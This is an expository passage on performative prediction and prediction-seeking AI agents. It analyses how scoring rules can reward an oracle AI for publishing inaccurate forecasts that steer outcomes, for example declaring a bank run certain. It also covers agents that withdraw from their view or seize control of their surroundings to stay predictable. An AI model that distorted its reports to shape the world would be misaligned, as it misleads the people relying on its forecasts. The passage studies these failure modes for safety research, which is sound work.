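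Other researchers have added surprise minimisation to an ordinary task. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies SMiRL to an agent that sets energy prices in a simulation. The agent's reward is

```
combined reward  =  energy reward  +  α × SMiRL reward
```

and the best value of α was about 0.12. Compared with an agent trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the energy reward alone, this agent produced more consistent energy use throughout the simulation and a more stable environment at the end. The predictability came from changes in how the simulated customers used energy, since the agent had no way to hide the data from itself. However, its designers chose α to suit the energy task, so the result doesn't show how far an agent would go if predictability were its only aim.

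### When the agent withdraws and when it takes control

An agent scored on predicting its observations withdraws from a noisy or complicated view if it can block the view easily and stay safe while doing so. It takes control of its environment if it has no safe way to block the view, as in Tetris, or if controlling the source of the noise would lead to fewer errors than blocking it. If the agent is instead scored on predicting a variable in the world, covering its sensor usually makes its predictions worse, so it has to learn about the variable, control it, or both.

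An agent that withdraws from the world to make its observations predictable may also need to control its surroundings. Suppose an agent has covered its camera, but about once every 20 steps a storm tears the cover off and causes two errors, an average of 0.1 errors per step. The agent could build a wall that keeps the storms out, but it would make eight errors during construction. It builds the wall only if its window is longer than 80 steps, and then covers its camera again. The longer an agent wants its observations to stay predictable, the more it can gain by controlling whatever might disturb them, even if it never intends to observe the world again.

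## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

A forecaster that publishes its predictions can influence the outcome without taking any other action, because people act on the predictions. Drivers who hear a forecast of heavy traffic take other roads, and depositors who read that a bank may fail withdraw their money. A prediction that changes the probability of the outcome it predicts is called a performative prediction.

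Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a fundraising appeal will reach its target. People give more readily to an appeal that looks likely to succeed, so the true probability of success depends on p. Call it f(p), and suppose that

```
f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p
```

The true probability of success is 0.42 if the forecaster calls success impossible and 0.72 if the forecaster calls it certain. A forecast of 0.5 is wrong because it makes the true probability 0.57. A forecast of 0.6 makes the true probability 0.6, so it is still correct after people respond to it. The forecast 0.6 is the only fixed point of f, the only p for which f(p) = p.

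### Whether a correct public forecast exists

*Reflexive Prediction* traces the belief that correct public forecasts of social events might be impossible to an infinite regress. A forecaster who allows for the public's reaction has to change the forecast, the public reacts to the new forecast, and the forecaster has to change it again. For the appeal, these corrections converge. Starting from 0.5, the corrected forecasts are 0.57, 0.591 and 0.597, and they approach 0.6. But suppose people avoid a beach when they expect a crowd, so that a forecast of p makes the probability of a crowd f(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 0.2 then makes the probability 0.8, a corrected forecast of 0.8 makes it 0.2, and the corrections never converge.

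*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's 1954 study of how polls affect elections showed that a forecaster can avoid the regress by solving f(p) = p and publishing the solution as the first forecast. For the beach, the solution is 0.5.

A solution exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump. *Performative Prediction* (2023) presents the argument in modern notation. Since f(p) is a probability, f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so by continuity it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. Simon made the same argument with a drawing of a square, in which any unbroken line from the left side to the right side must cross or touch the diagonal. For forecasts of several quantities at once, both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this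 result to more dimensions.

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because nobody else hears it, from a public one. Their example was the price of a commodity, which depends on what suppliers expect and therefore on any price forecast they believe. They concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction. This seems too optimistic, because the forecaster has to know the whole function f, including how far the public will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. A correct public forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster finding it.

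Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like the drivers, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like the depositors. If everyone is a hermit, f falls as p rises and, if it has no jumps, crosses the diagonal exactly once. If everyone is a tracker, f rises with p and can cross the diagonal several times. In Palacio-Vera's model, people also revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how widely the public believes it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't.

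If the probability of an outcome does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster publishes the probability of a large number of cases. If that probability is above one half, policymakers impose social distancing, and there are few cases. Otherwise they do nothing, and there are many cases.

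```
f(p) = 1   if p is at most 0.5
f(p) = 0   if p is above 0.5
```

No forecast is correct. The best forecast under the Brier score is 0.5, for a loss of 0.25. Any lower forecast would be followed by a surge (an outcome of 1) and any higher one by no surge (an outcome of 0), so both would have a larger loss. The forecaster therefore announces a 50% chance of a surge, even though the surge is then certain to happen.

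Real responses always have some jumps. An election result, for example, can change only by whole votes. If voters react at many different thresholds, each jump is tiny, and some forecast will be very nearly correct. The Covid example has no such forecast because the outcome depends on one decision with one threshold. Correct forecasts can also be impossible for reasons other than jumps. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a model of trade under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

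A correct forecast may also be a bad one to publish. Suppose the policymakers respond less abruptly, so that the probability of distancing rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.4 to 1 at a forecast of 0.6. The function f is now continuous, and its fixed point is 0.5. If the forecaster publishes 0.5, the forecast is correct and a surge occurs half the time. A forecast of 0.7 would be wrong but would prevent the surge.

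In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy in general. He proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, and shows that such predictions are often undesirable. His standard of accuracy must be weaker than requiring a fixed point, since the first Covid example has none. He draws on outcome indistinguishability, which requires that a given set of tests cannot distinguish real outcomes from outcomes generated by the forecasts. To see how a weaker standard can help, suppose the forecaster in the first Covid example publishes 0.49 and 0.51 equally often. Every forecast is badly wrong, but cases surge half the time, which matches the average forecast.

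### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually wrong

Even if a correct forecast exists and the forecaster knows it, a proper scoring rule may reward a different one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, with oracle AI in mind. Oracle AI is a proposed kind of AI system that makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals of its own. They assume that the forecaster knows f and chooses the performatively optimal forecast, which has the highest expected score once its effect on the outcome is counted.

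For the fundraising appeal, the expected Brier loss is the divergence plus the entropy, as before, but both now depend on p:

```
loss  =  (p − f(p))²  +  f(p)(1 − f(p))
      =  0.42 − 0.54p + 0.4p²
```

The loss is lowest at p = 0.54/0.8 = 0.675.

| Forecast | True probability | Divergence | Entropy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.00276 | 0.23499 | 0.23775 |
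| 0.75 | 0.645 | 0.01103 | 0.22898 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.0784 | 0.2016 | 0.28 |

Overstating the probability makes success more likely and the outcome less uncertain. The entropy falls by about 0.005, while the divergence rises by less than 0.003. Any forecast between 0.6 and 0.75 has a lower expected loss than the correct one.

A slight exaggeration always raises the forecaster's expected score here, because near the fixed point the divergence grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the entropy falls roughly in proportion to it. If the forecaster says 0.61, the true probability becomes 0.603, the divergence is 0.00005, and the entropy falls by 0.0006.

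We can also understand the incentive by treating a forecast as a bet. A forecaster who says 0.6 has a Brier loss of 0.16 if the appeal succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, so it prefers that the appeal succeed. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on which the paper is based, compares this forecaster to a trader who has bought many securities that each pay $1 if an event happens. The trader would buy one more at a small loss if the purchase made the event more likely, because the others would then be worth more. Similarly, the bettors in Paris could gain from warming the thermometer only because they had already bet on the temperature.

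A forecaster who says 0.5 has no such stake, because the loss is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If the fixed point is 0.5, whether exaggerating lowers the expected loss depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. With f(p) = 0.35 + 0.3p, every other forecast has a higher expected loss than 0.5. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the only fixed point is again 0.5, but its expected loss of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. Forecasting 1 makes the true probability 0.8 and gives an expected loss of 0.2. Forecasting 0 gives the same expected loss.

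With a stronger influence, the best forecast for the appeal is also an extreme one. Suppose

```
f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p
loss = 0.3 − 0.1p
```

The fixed point is still 0.6 and its loss is still 0.24, but now the loss keeps falling all the way to p = 1. The forecaster therefore announces that success is certain, although the true probability is then 0.8. Its loss is 0.2, made up of a divergence of 0.04 and an entropy of 0.16, which is lower than the 0.24 it would get from the accurate forecast of 0.6.

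When people react against the forecast, the forecaster understates the probability instead. If f(p) = 0.78 − 0.3p, the fixed point is again 0.6, but the best forecast is about 0.581, which makes the true probability 0.606. As before, the forecaster gives up some accuracy to move the true probability further from one half.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no choice of scoring rule avoids the problem entirely. For any strictly proper rule and any point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a function f whose only fixed point is that point, but for which some inaccurate forecast scores better than it. Their proof starts with a world in which every forecast is accurate. In that world, a strictly proper rule gives some forecasts a higher expected score than the given point. The proof then moves the true probability slightly from each forecast toward the given point, which makes that point the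 only fixed point. If the change is small enough, at least one of the forecasts that scored better still does, although it is now slightly wrong.

They also show that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family of functions, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point that leaves every outcome possible. An exception occurs only if the forecast has no influence at that exact point or the forecaster has no stake there. (With more than two outcomes, it is enough that the forecast has no influence in some direction.) A fixed point at 0 or 1, however, is always optimal under the Brier score, because its expected loss is zero.

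Every fixed point is performatively stable, meaning it scores best against the outcome probabilities it produces, if those are held fixed. A forecast of 0.6 for the appeal is stable but not optimal. The forecaster gains by moving away from 0.6 only because changing the forecast also changes the probability of the outcome.

### How large the error can be

To find the best forecast for any smooth f, set the slope of the expected Brier loss to zero:

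```
2(p − f(p)) − f′(p)(2p − 1)  =  0
p − f(p)  =  f′(p) × (p − 0.5)
```

Here f′(p) is the slope of f, the rate at which the truth changes with the forecast. The forecaster's error is its influence times the distance of its forecast from one half. For the appeal, the error is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525, the difference between the forecast of 0.675 and the truth of 0.6225. When the best forecast is 0 or 1, the right-hand side gives only an upper limit on the error. In the second version of the appeal, that limit is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.2.

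A probability is at most 0.5 away from one half, so under the Brier score the error is never more than half the steepest slope of f. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for strictly proper rules in general, provided the functions are smooth enough. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. With two outcomes, the limit is

```
error  ≤  |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p)
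```

The slope G′(p) is the forecaster's stake in the event, and the curvature G″(p) measures how heavily the rule penalizes a small misstatement. The error can be large if the forecaster's influence and stake are large and the penalty is small.

In their simulations with straight-line functions whose slope lies between 0 and 1, the worst error reaches this limit for slopes up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.5, the worst error under the Brier score is 25 percentage points. At steeper slopes it shrinks, because the true probability follows the forecast more closely and the forecast can't go below 0 or above 1.

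The logarithmic score keeps the error smaller, limiting it to a little over a fifth of the slope, compared with half for the Brier score. In the first version of the appeal, the best forecast is about 0.67, close to the Brier result. In the second version, it is about 0.82, which makes the true probability 0.71, whereas the Brier score rewards a claim of certainty. Under the logarithmic score, no forecaster would claim certainty about an event that might not happen, since being wrong would mean an infinite loss.

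An accurate forecast can still be very far from the fixed point. If the steepest slope L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the forecast's distance from it is at most the error divided by 1 − L. For the appeal, that is 0.0525/0.7 = 0.075, which is exactly the distance from 0.675 to 0.6. As L approaches 1, the limit becomes useless. Oesterheld and colleagues give a function similar to this one:

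```
f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p   if p is below 0.8
f(p) = 0.8             otherwise
```

The only fixed point is 0.8, where the expected Brier loss is 0.16. But forecasting 0 makes the true probability 0.024 and reduces the expected loss to 0.024. That forecast is off by only 2.4 percentage points, yet it makes a likely event rare. For this reason, the earlier post warns that giving an oracle a problem with a unique and safe fixed point would not be enough to ensure safety.

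To see how large the errors might typically be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, scored by the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score. For each simulated world, they drew five random probability distributions, one for each outcome. The true distribution is the average of these five, weighted by the forecast probabilities, so if the forecaster names one outcome with certainty, the true distribution is the one drawn for that outcome. They generated 1,000 worlds and dropped 52 in which the calculation took more than two minutes, leaving 948.

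| Distance from the best forecast | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the true probabilities (inaccuracy) | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| To the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Wrongly shifting 7 percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.1, and shifting 11 points gives about 0.15. The typical error is therefore noticeable but far from the maximum of 1.41, which is the distance between two forecasts that are each certain of a different outcome.

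However, forecasts have a lot of influence in these worlds, because naming one outcome rather than another replaces the true distribution with an unrelated one. The paper's regression lines imply that the average sensitivity, the counterpart of the slope for five outcomes, was about 0.56. Few published forecasts can have that much effect on what they predict. But influence correlated only moderately with the error (0.31), and the location of the fixed point correlated somewhat more strongly (0.41). The error tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability, which fits the idea that a forecaster with a bigger stake has more reason to exaggerate.

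### Choosing the scoring rule to limit the error

Since the limit on the error depends on the ratio of G′ to G″, a designer could look for a scoring rule that makes this ratio small everywhere. With two outcomes, that is possible. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule for which G is an exponential function:

```
G(p) = e^(Kp) / K        G′(p) = e^(Kp)        G″(p) = K × e^(Kp)
```

The ratio is 1/K at every p, so the error is at most the steepest slope of f divided by K. With a slope of 0.3 and K = 30, it is at most 0.01. In the first version of the appeal, the best forecast falls from 0.675 to 0.614, and the truth is then 0.604. The designer can make the error as small as desired by raising K, as long as the slope has a known maximum.

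The drawback is that the penalty for the same misstatement varies with the true probability q, in proportion to e^(Kq). With K = 30, the penalty is 148 times higher at 2/3 than at 1/2, and about 3.3 million times higher at 3/4 than at 1/4, so an error that costs the forecaster one cent at 1/4 costs about $33,000 at 3/4. Halving the permitted error to 0.005 requires K = 60, which squares these ratios.

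Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert this way, and that an AI trained with such a rule might learn to predict much worse at some probabilities than at others. They also prove that for every rule with this guarantee, the spread of penalties has to grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even if the true probability always stays between 1/4 and 3/4.

With three outcomes, even this solution is unavailable. For any given amount of influence, there is an error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. With two outcomes, a forecast can only be too high or too low, but with three it can also misstate how the remaining probability is divided. The possible forecasts can be pictured as points on a map, where height is the expected score of honest forecasting. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world in which the forecaster can misstate along a contour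 line, staying at the same height, and the true probabilities shift uphill in response. A scoring rule could prevent this only if its penalty for moving along the contour were large compared with the steepness of the hill. But every rule has some stretch of contour that is nearly straight, and the penalty there is too small.

The error that the proof guarantees is small. For a sensitivity of 0.3, it is a distance of less than 0.004, far below the average in the simulation. The theorem shows that no rule can eliminate the error for three outcomes, but not how close a good rule could come. Boeken and colleagues prove another general impossibility result, for forecasts conditional on some further variable, such as whether policymakers impose distancing. Both results concern rules that score a forecast against the outcome in the usual way, and other ways of rewarding a forecaster may avoid them.

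### Choosing between accurate forecasts

Suppose a designer did find a way to make the forecaster report only fixed points. If there were several, the forecaster could still choose between them. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run is

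```
f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)
```

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these three forecasts are fixed points. If the newspaper forecasts 0.1, most readers leave their money in the bank, so a run is unlikely. A forecast of 0.9 makes readers rush to withdraw, so a run is almost certain.

| Forecast of a run | True probability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
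| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Accurate forecasts have no divergence, so their expected loss is all entropy. This loss is 0.09 for forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6. An accurate forecaster rewarded by the Brier score therefore avoids the middle fixed point and is indifferent between the other two, although depositors care whether their bank will probably survive or probably face a run.

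The newspaper couldn't learn this from the forecaster's record. If it published a forecast of 0.9 for many such banks, about 90% of them would suffer runs, and the forecaster would look well calibrated. But the record wouldn't show that a forecast of 0.1 would have been equally accurate and would have prevented most of the runs.

For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point over those in between. A rule that treats the two outcomes symmetrically favours the fixed point with the lowest entropy. Other rules can favour one outcome even if this leaves more uncertainty. For example, suppose the newspaper's score is the negative of the Brier loss, plus a bonus of 1 point whenever there is a run. The rule is still strictly proper, because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast and so doesn't change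 which forecast is best for a forecaster with no influence. But if the probability of a run is p, an accurate forecast now has an expected score of p², which is 0.81 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.1, so the rule rewards the forecaster for causing a run. A bonus for each day without a run would have the opposite effect.

The exponential rule has the same property. It keeps the error small, but its expected score for honest forecasts rises with p, so among the accurate forecasts it favours 0.9. To make it favour 0.1, the designer would have to reverse the rule, which requires knowing in advance which outcome is better.

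If the forecaster is free to report any number, the Brier score alone breaks the tie. A forecast of 1 makes a run 94.6% likely, for an expected loss of 0.054. The best low forecast, about 0.03, has an expected loss of about 0.078. The forecaster therefore announces that a run is certain. It does so because f happens to leave less uncertainty at the top of its range than at the bottom, and the interests of the bank and its customers play no part in the choice.

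### Why a one-step horizon does not remove the incentive

Each of these examples involves one forecast and one outcome, so a forecaster that optimizes only its next score has the same incentive to steer the outcome as one that optimizes its score over a thousand steps.

The earlier agent deliberately mispredicted a coin toss so that the machine would switch to a two-headed coin. It did this only to score better on later predictions, so a one-step horizon would stop it. A one-step horizon would not stop the false forecast in the fundraising appeal, which loses some accuracy but reduces the uncertainty in the same step. Discounting doesn't change the best forecast either. The horizon function multiplies the whole loss for a step by one weight, which shrinks the divergence and the entropy equally, so the best forecast remains 0.675.

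A single step can also last a long time. If a forecaster publishes the probability that a country will default within ten years and receives one score at the end, people have ten years to respond to the forecast. Having the forecaster consider only its next score doesn't limit how much its forecast can change the world before then.

The incentive exists only if the forecaster chooses its forecast as an action. A fixed-rule agent that reports its own probabilities, and allows for its effect on the appeal, would report 0.6 rather than 0.675. According to the earlier post, an oracle that chooses its forecast for the score essentially acts like an agent trying to shape the world, even though it only makes predictions. Such an oracle would still announce a run if it were asked about one bank on one day, with no later score to gain.

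## Beliefs that make themselves true and agents that predict their own actions

A belief can affect its own truth even if nobody publishes it. A climber who is sure of reaching a hold may reach it because of that confidence. Philosophers study such beliefs with epistemic decision theory, which evaluates credences (degrees of belief from 0 to 1) much as ordinary decision theory evaluates actions, except that it judges credences by their accuracy.

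Philosophers usually use the theory to justify rules of rational belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, its arguments are inspired by utility-based arguments about choice. One of these arguments is that anyone whose credences violate the axioms of probability could have had other credences that were more accurate whatever turned out to be true.

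Such arguments usually assume that the truth doesn't depend on the credences, which is also the condition under which a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein (2017) find the same assumption in Leonard Savage's theory of practical choice and give an example of ignoring it. Whether you eat well or go hungry tonight, you save money by leaving the oven off, so if you ignored the oven's effect on whether you eat, you would never cook.

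### A leap and a bribe

Hilary Greaves (2013) dropped this assumption and constructed cases in which credences affect the truth. In one of them, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x, so his expected Brier loss is

```
x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x²  =  x(1 − x)
```

Every credence is a fixed point, so the divergence is always zero and the whole loss is entropy. The expected loss is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, and zero at 0 or 1. If Bob chose his credence for accuracy alone, he would be certain either that he will succeed or that he will fall, and he would have no preference between the two.

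In the other case, Emily can see a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. Emily also has a credence about each of these ten children, and the best she can do is to match that probability. Her expected loss, summed over all eleven children, is

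```
(1 − x)²  +  10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2)  =  1 + 3x − 1.5x²
```

| Credence in the visible child | Chance that each other child comes out | Loss on the visible child | Loss on the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe". If Emily denies what she can plainly see, the divergence part of her loss rises by 1, but the entropy part falls by 2.5. The fundraising forecaster exaggerated only a little, because its error and its gain concerned the same event. Emily's error concerns one child and her gain concerns ten others, so she minimizes her loss by being as wrong as possible about the one child.

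Taking the bribe lowers Emily's total loss only if there are more than four children in the summerhouse. With exactly four, every value of x gives a total loss of 1. Under the logarithmic score, a credence of 0 would give her an infinite loss, but a credence of about 0.06 would still do better than the honest belief, with an expected loss of 6 bits instead of 10. Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, someone can construct a case in which taking the bribe gives a better score.

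### The causal and evidential verdicts

Decision theorists disagree about how to account for the effects of a choice. In the evidential version, the agent evaluates a credence using the probabilities it would have on learning that it had adopted that credence. In the causal version, it uses the probabilities that would result from adopting it. Both versions imply that Bob should be certain one way or the other and that Emily should take the bribe, because in both of Greaves's cases the credence itself causes the outcome.

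The evidential and causal versions lead to different credences when a credence is evidence about the outcome but doesn't affect it. Suppose confidence doesn't help Bob jump, but strong legs make people both more confident and better at jumping, so that people with credence x succeed in a fraction x of their attempts. In the evidential version, Bob's expected loss is still x(1 − x), so he should still be certain. In the causal version, his chance of success depends on his legs, not on his credence. If he currently puts that chance at 0.6, his expected loss is (x − 0.6)² + 0.24, so he should keep his credence at 0.6.

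Greaves concluded that a variant of the causal version handles most cases well, but that in some cases, including Emily's, every version she considered fails. It seems irrational for Emily to deny that a child is standing in front of her, however much accuracy she gains in her other beliefs.

### What the replies cost

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that accuracy can require an agent to violate the axioms of probability. Konek and Levinstein describe a case similar to his. Alice's insecure boss can tell how confident she is that he will promote her. He will certainly promote her if her credence is below 0.5, and certainly won't otherwise. As in the Covid forecast with a sharp threshold, no credence is correct. We can score Alice by adding the loss on her credence that he will promote her to the loss on her credence that he won't.

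| Credence in promotion | Credence in no promotion | Outcome | Total Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | Promotion | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No promotion | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No promotion | 0.25 |

The last pair has the lowest loss available, although its credences add up to 1.5. Alice keeps the first credence at 0.5 to avoid changing the outcome, and sets the second to match the outcome. But if she bets by these credences, she will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if he promotes her and $1 for a ticket worth $1 if he doesn't. She will have spent $1.50 to receive $1. An agent with such credences also can't use the value recursion in the usual way, because the recursion takes an average weighted by probabilities that add up to 1.

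James Joyce instead requires a credence to remain best after the agent has adopted it and knows that it has done so. Emily's false belief fails this test because, after adopting it, she still knows that there is a child in front of her, so by her evidence a credence of 1 would be more accurate. Her honest credence passes. Every credence passes for Bob, and none passes for Alice. If Bob chooses among his options by expected accuracy, he ends up at 0 or 1 again. Joyce accepts some beliefs of this kind because he thinks believing something improbable need not be a fault if the belief helps make itself true.

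Konek and Levinstein reach the same verdicts in these cases by distinguishing the state of having a credence from the act of adopting it. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in her record. They argue that an act is good if it changes the world as desired, whereas a credence is good if it fits the world as it is. In the previous section's terms, they require a credence to be performatively stable, but the act of adopting it can still be judged by whether it is performatively optimal.

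This has unwelcome consequences. Emily must take an expected loss of 2.5 when she knows she could have had a loss of 1. Konek and Levinstein accept this and compare the bribe to buying your partner socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks, so that the present matches her wishes, but in the wrong way. They also accept that Alice is irrational whatever she believes, and blame the world rather than the theory.

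Konek and Levinstein also need an extra principle to condemn Emily's false belief. Under a proper scoring rule, someone who sincerely has a credence of 0 expects that credence to be the most accurate. They therefore have Emily estimate accuracy using the objective chances instead of her own credences, and she knows those chances from her evidence. They concede that this principle isn't fully general, because a bribe could also reward her for false beliefs about the chances.

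In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) discusses a case she calls the Probabilistic Liar. She proposes that an agent should suspend judgment about a proposition if the agent's own credence in it can be evidence about whether it is true. The agent then doesn't have to choose a probability it knows is wrong. But an agent that suspends judgment has no probability to score, and would need another way to plan.

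None of these replies gives a prediction-seeking agent a reason to refuse the bribe. Konek and Levinstein say that someone who cares only about accuracy has a practical reason to accept it, just as someone who cares only about apple pie has a practical reason to get more pie. The prediction-seeking agent's utility is accuracy alone, so if it can choose its beliefs, it will choose Emily's false one, even if that makes it epistemically irrational. If a fixed rule produces its beliefs, it can't decide to believe that the child isn't there, but it might choose an action that erases its memory of the child.

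### How Self-AIXI predicts and improves itself

An agent can also have beliefs about its own future actions. AIXI doesn't need them, because it calculates the best action for every possible future. It has to repeat much of this work after each new observation. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent in 2023 that replaces most of this planning with predictions of its own behaviour. They call it Self-AIXI, and it works as follows:

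1. It forecasts observations and rewards with a mixture of candidate environments, as AIXI does.
2. It forecasts its own actions with a second mixture, made up of candidate policies.
3. For each action it could take now, it calculates the expected reward if it took that action and then behaved as the second mixture predicts.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.
5. It updates the policy mixture by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to policies that assigned a high probability to the action it took.

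In step 4, the agent improves on the behaviour it predicted for itself. In step 5, it adds this improvement to its prediction, so the next improvement starts from a better policy. Catt and colleagues compare this with MuZero, a game-playing program that plans ahead and then trains itself to predict the moves its planning recommended.

For example, suppose the agent repeatedly plays the two-press game with the lamp, receives a reward of 1 for each green, and knows the lamp's probabilities. After pressing B first, it would always make the better second press, but its policy mixture gives this only a 50% chance. Its calculation before the first press is then:

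```
press A:  0.6 + 0.5                              = 1.10
press B:  0.4 + 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.55          = 0.95
```

The self-predicting agent presses A, whereas AIXI would press B for an expected reward of 1.24. The self-predicting agent would switch to B if it gave itself more than about a 76% chance of making the better second press. At 90%, for example, it would value B at 1.18. But as long as it keeps pressing A first, it never observes which second press it would make after B, so it may underestimate that chance forever.

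Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, under an assumption that excludes this trap. Roughly, the agent's predicted behaviour mustn't fall much further short of the best possible play after actions it doesn't take than after actions it does. They conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases. They haven't yet found an interesting class of environments and policies that satisfies all the conditions for a stronger result, that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally wherever some policy could learn to do so.

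They also tested practical approximations of both agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation outperformed the AIXI approximation in three and did equally well in the other two.

Self-AIXI gets no reward for correctly predicting its own action. The expected values in step 3 include only rewards from the environment, and self-prediction helps by making these values more accurate. Like AIXI, the agent would give up any amount of predictability for more reward.

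### Predicting actions and observations together

Self-AIXI keeps one mixture for itself and another for its environment, so it learns nothing about the rest of the world from its own action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two into a single mixture of whole "universes", each of which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates its beliefs about itself and its surroundings with one application of Bayes' rule.

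This matters when the surroundings contain a similar agent. Suppose two agents must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Our agent considers four universes:

| What the agent does | What the other does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.4 |
| Defects | Defects | 0.4 |
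| Cooperates | Defects | 0.1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0.1 |

Given that it cooperates, the agent thinks the other will cooperate with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Given that it defects, this probability falls to 0.2. It expects a payoff of 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it kept its beliefs about itself and the other agent in separate mixtures, it would think the other cooperates with probability 0.5 in either case. It would then expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

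The paper argues that agents of this kind should expect such similarities because of their simplicity prior. A program that generates two copies of the same agent has to describe that agent only once, so it is shorter than a program that generates two unrelated agents, and the prior gives it more weight.

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about whether the agent should act on this correlation, as they did about Bob's strong legs. Here, the agent gets more by defecting whatever the other agent does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if it defects), so a causal decision theorist would defect even against an exact copy. The paper defends cooperating, the evidential choice, as rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

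The paper also addresses the regress in which one agent predicts another that is predicting the first. Its convergence guarantee requires the true universe, including both agents, to be among the candidates. The paper meets this requirement with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. The oracle may answer at random when any definite answer would make itself false. No practical agent has such a device, but the construction shows that the agents' mutual predictions can be consistent.

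These agents still maximise reward. They cooperate because they expect cooperation to bring them more reward, and they predict their own actions because those predictions help them estimate how much reward they will get.

### Being predictable to oneself

An agent whose utility depends on predicting its own actions would behave differently. Suppose a guard robot patrols either the left or the right corridor each night, and a burglar studies its past patrols. If the robot always goes left, the burglar enters on the right every night. If it tosses a coin each night, the burglar finds the risk too high and stays away. The robot sees an empty corridor in either case and gets a reward of 1 for each night without a burglary. It predicts its choice of corridor before making it, and then predicts what it will see. The table gives the results for ten nights once the burglar knows the robot's habits.

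| Routine | Reward | Correct predictions of what it sees | Correct predictions of its own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin toss | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Secret schedule | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If only the first two routines are available, a reward-maximiser chooses the coin. A prediction-seeking agent that scores only its predictions of what it sees is indifferent, because it can predict an empty corridor under both. If the agent also scores its predictions of its own choices, it goes left every night and lets the burglar in. The designer could add the reward to b times the number of correct self-predictions, but the agent would still choose the fixed routine if b were greater than 2.

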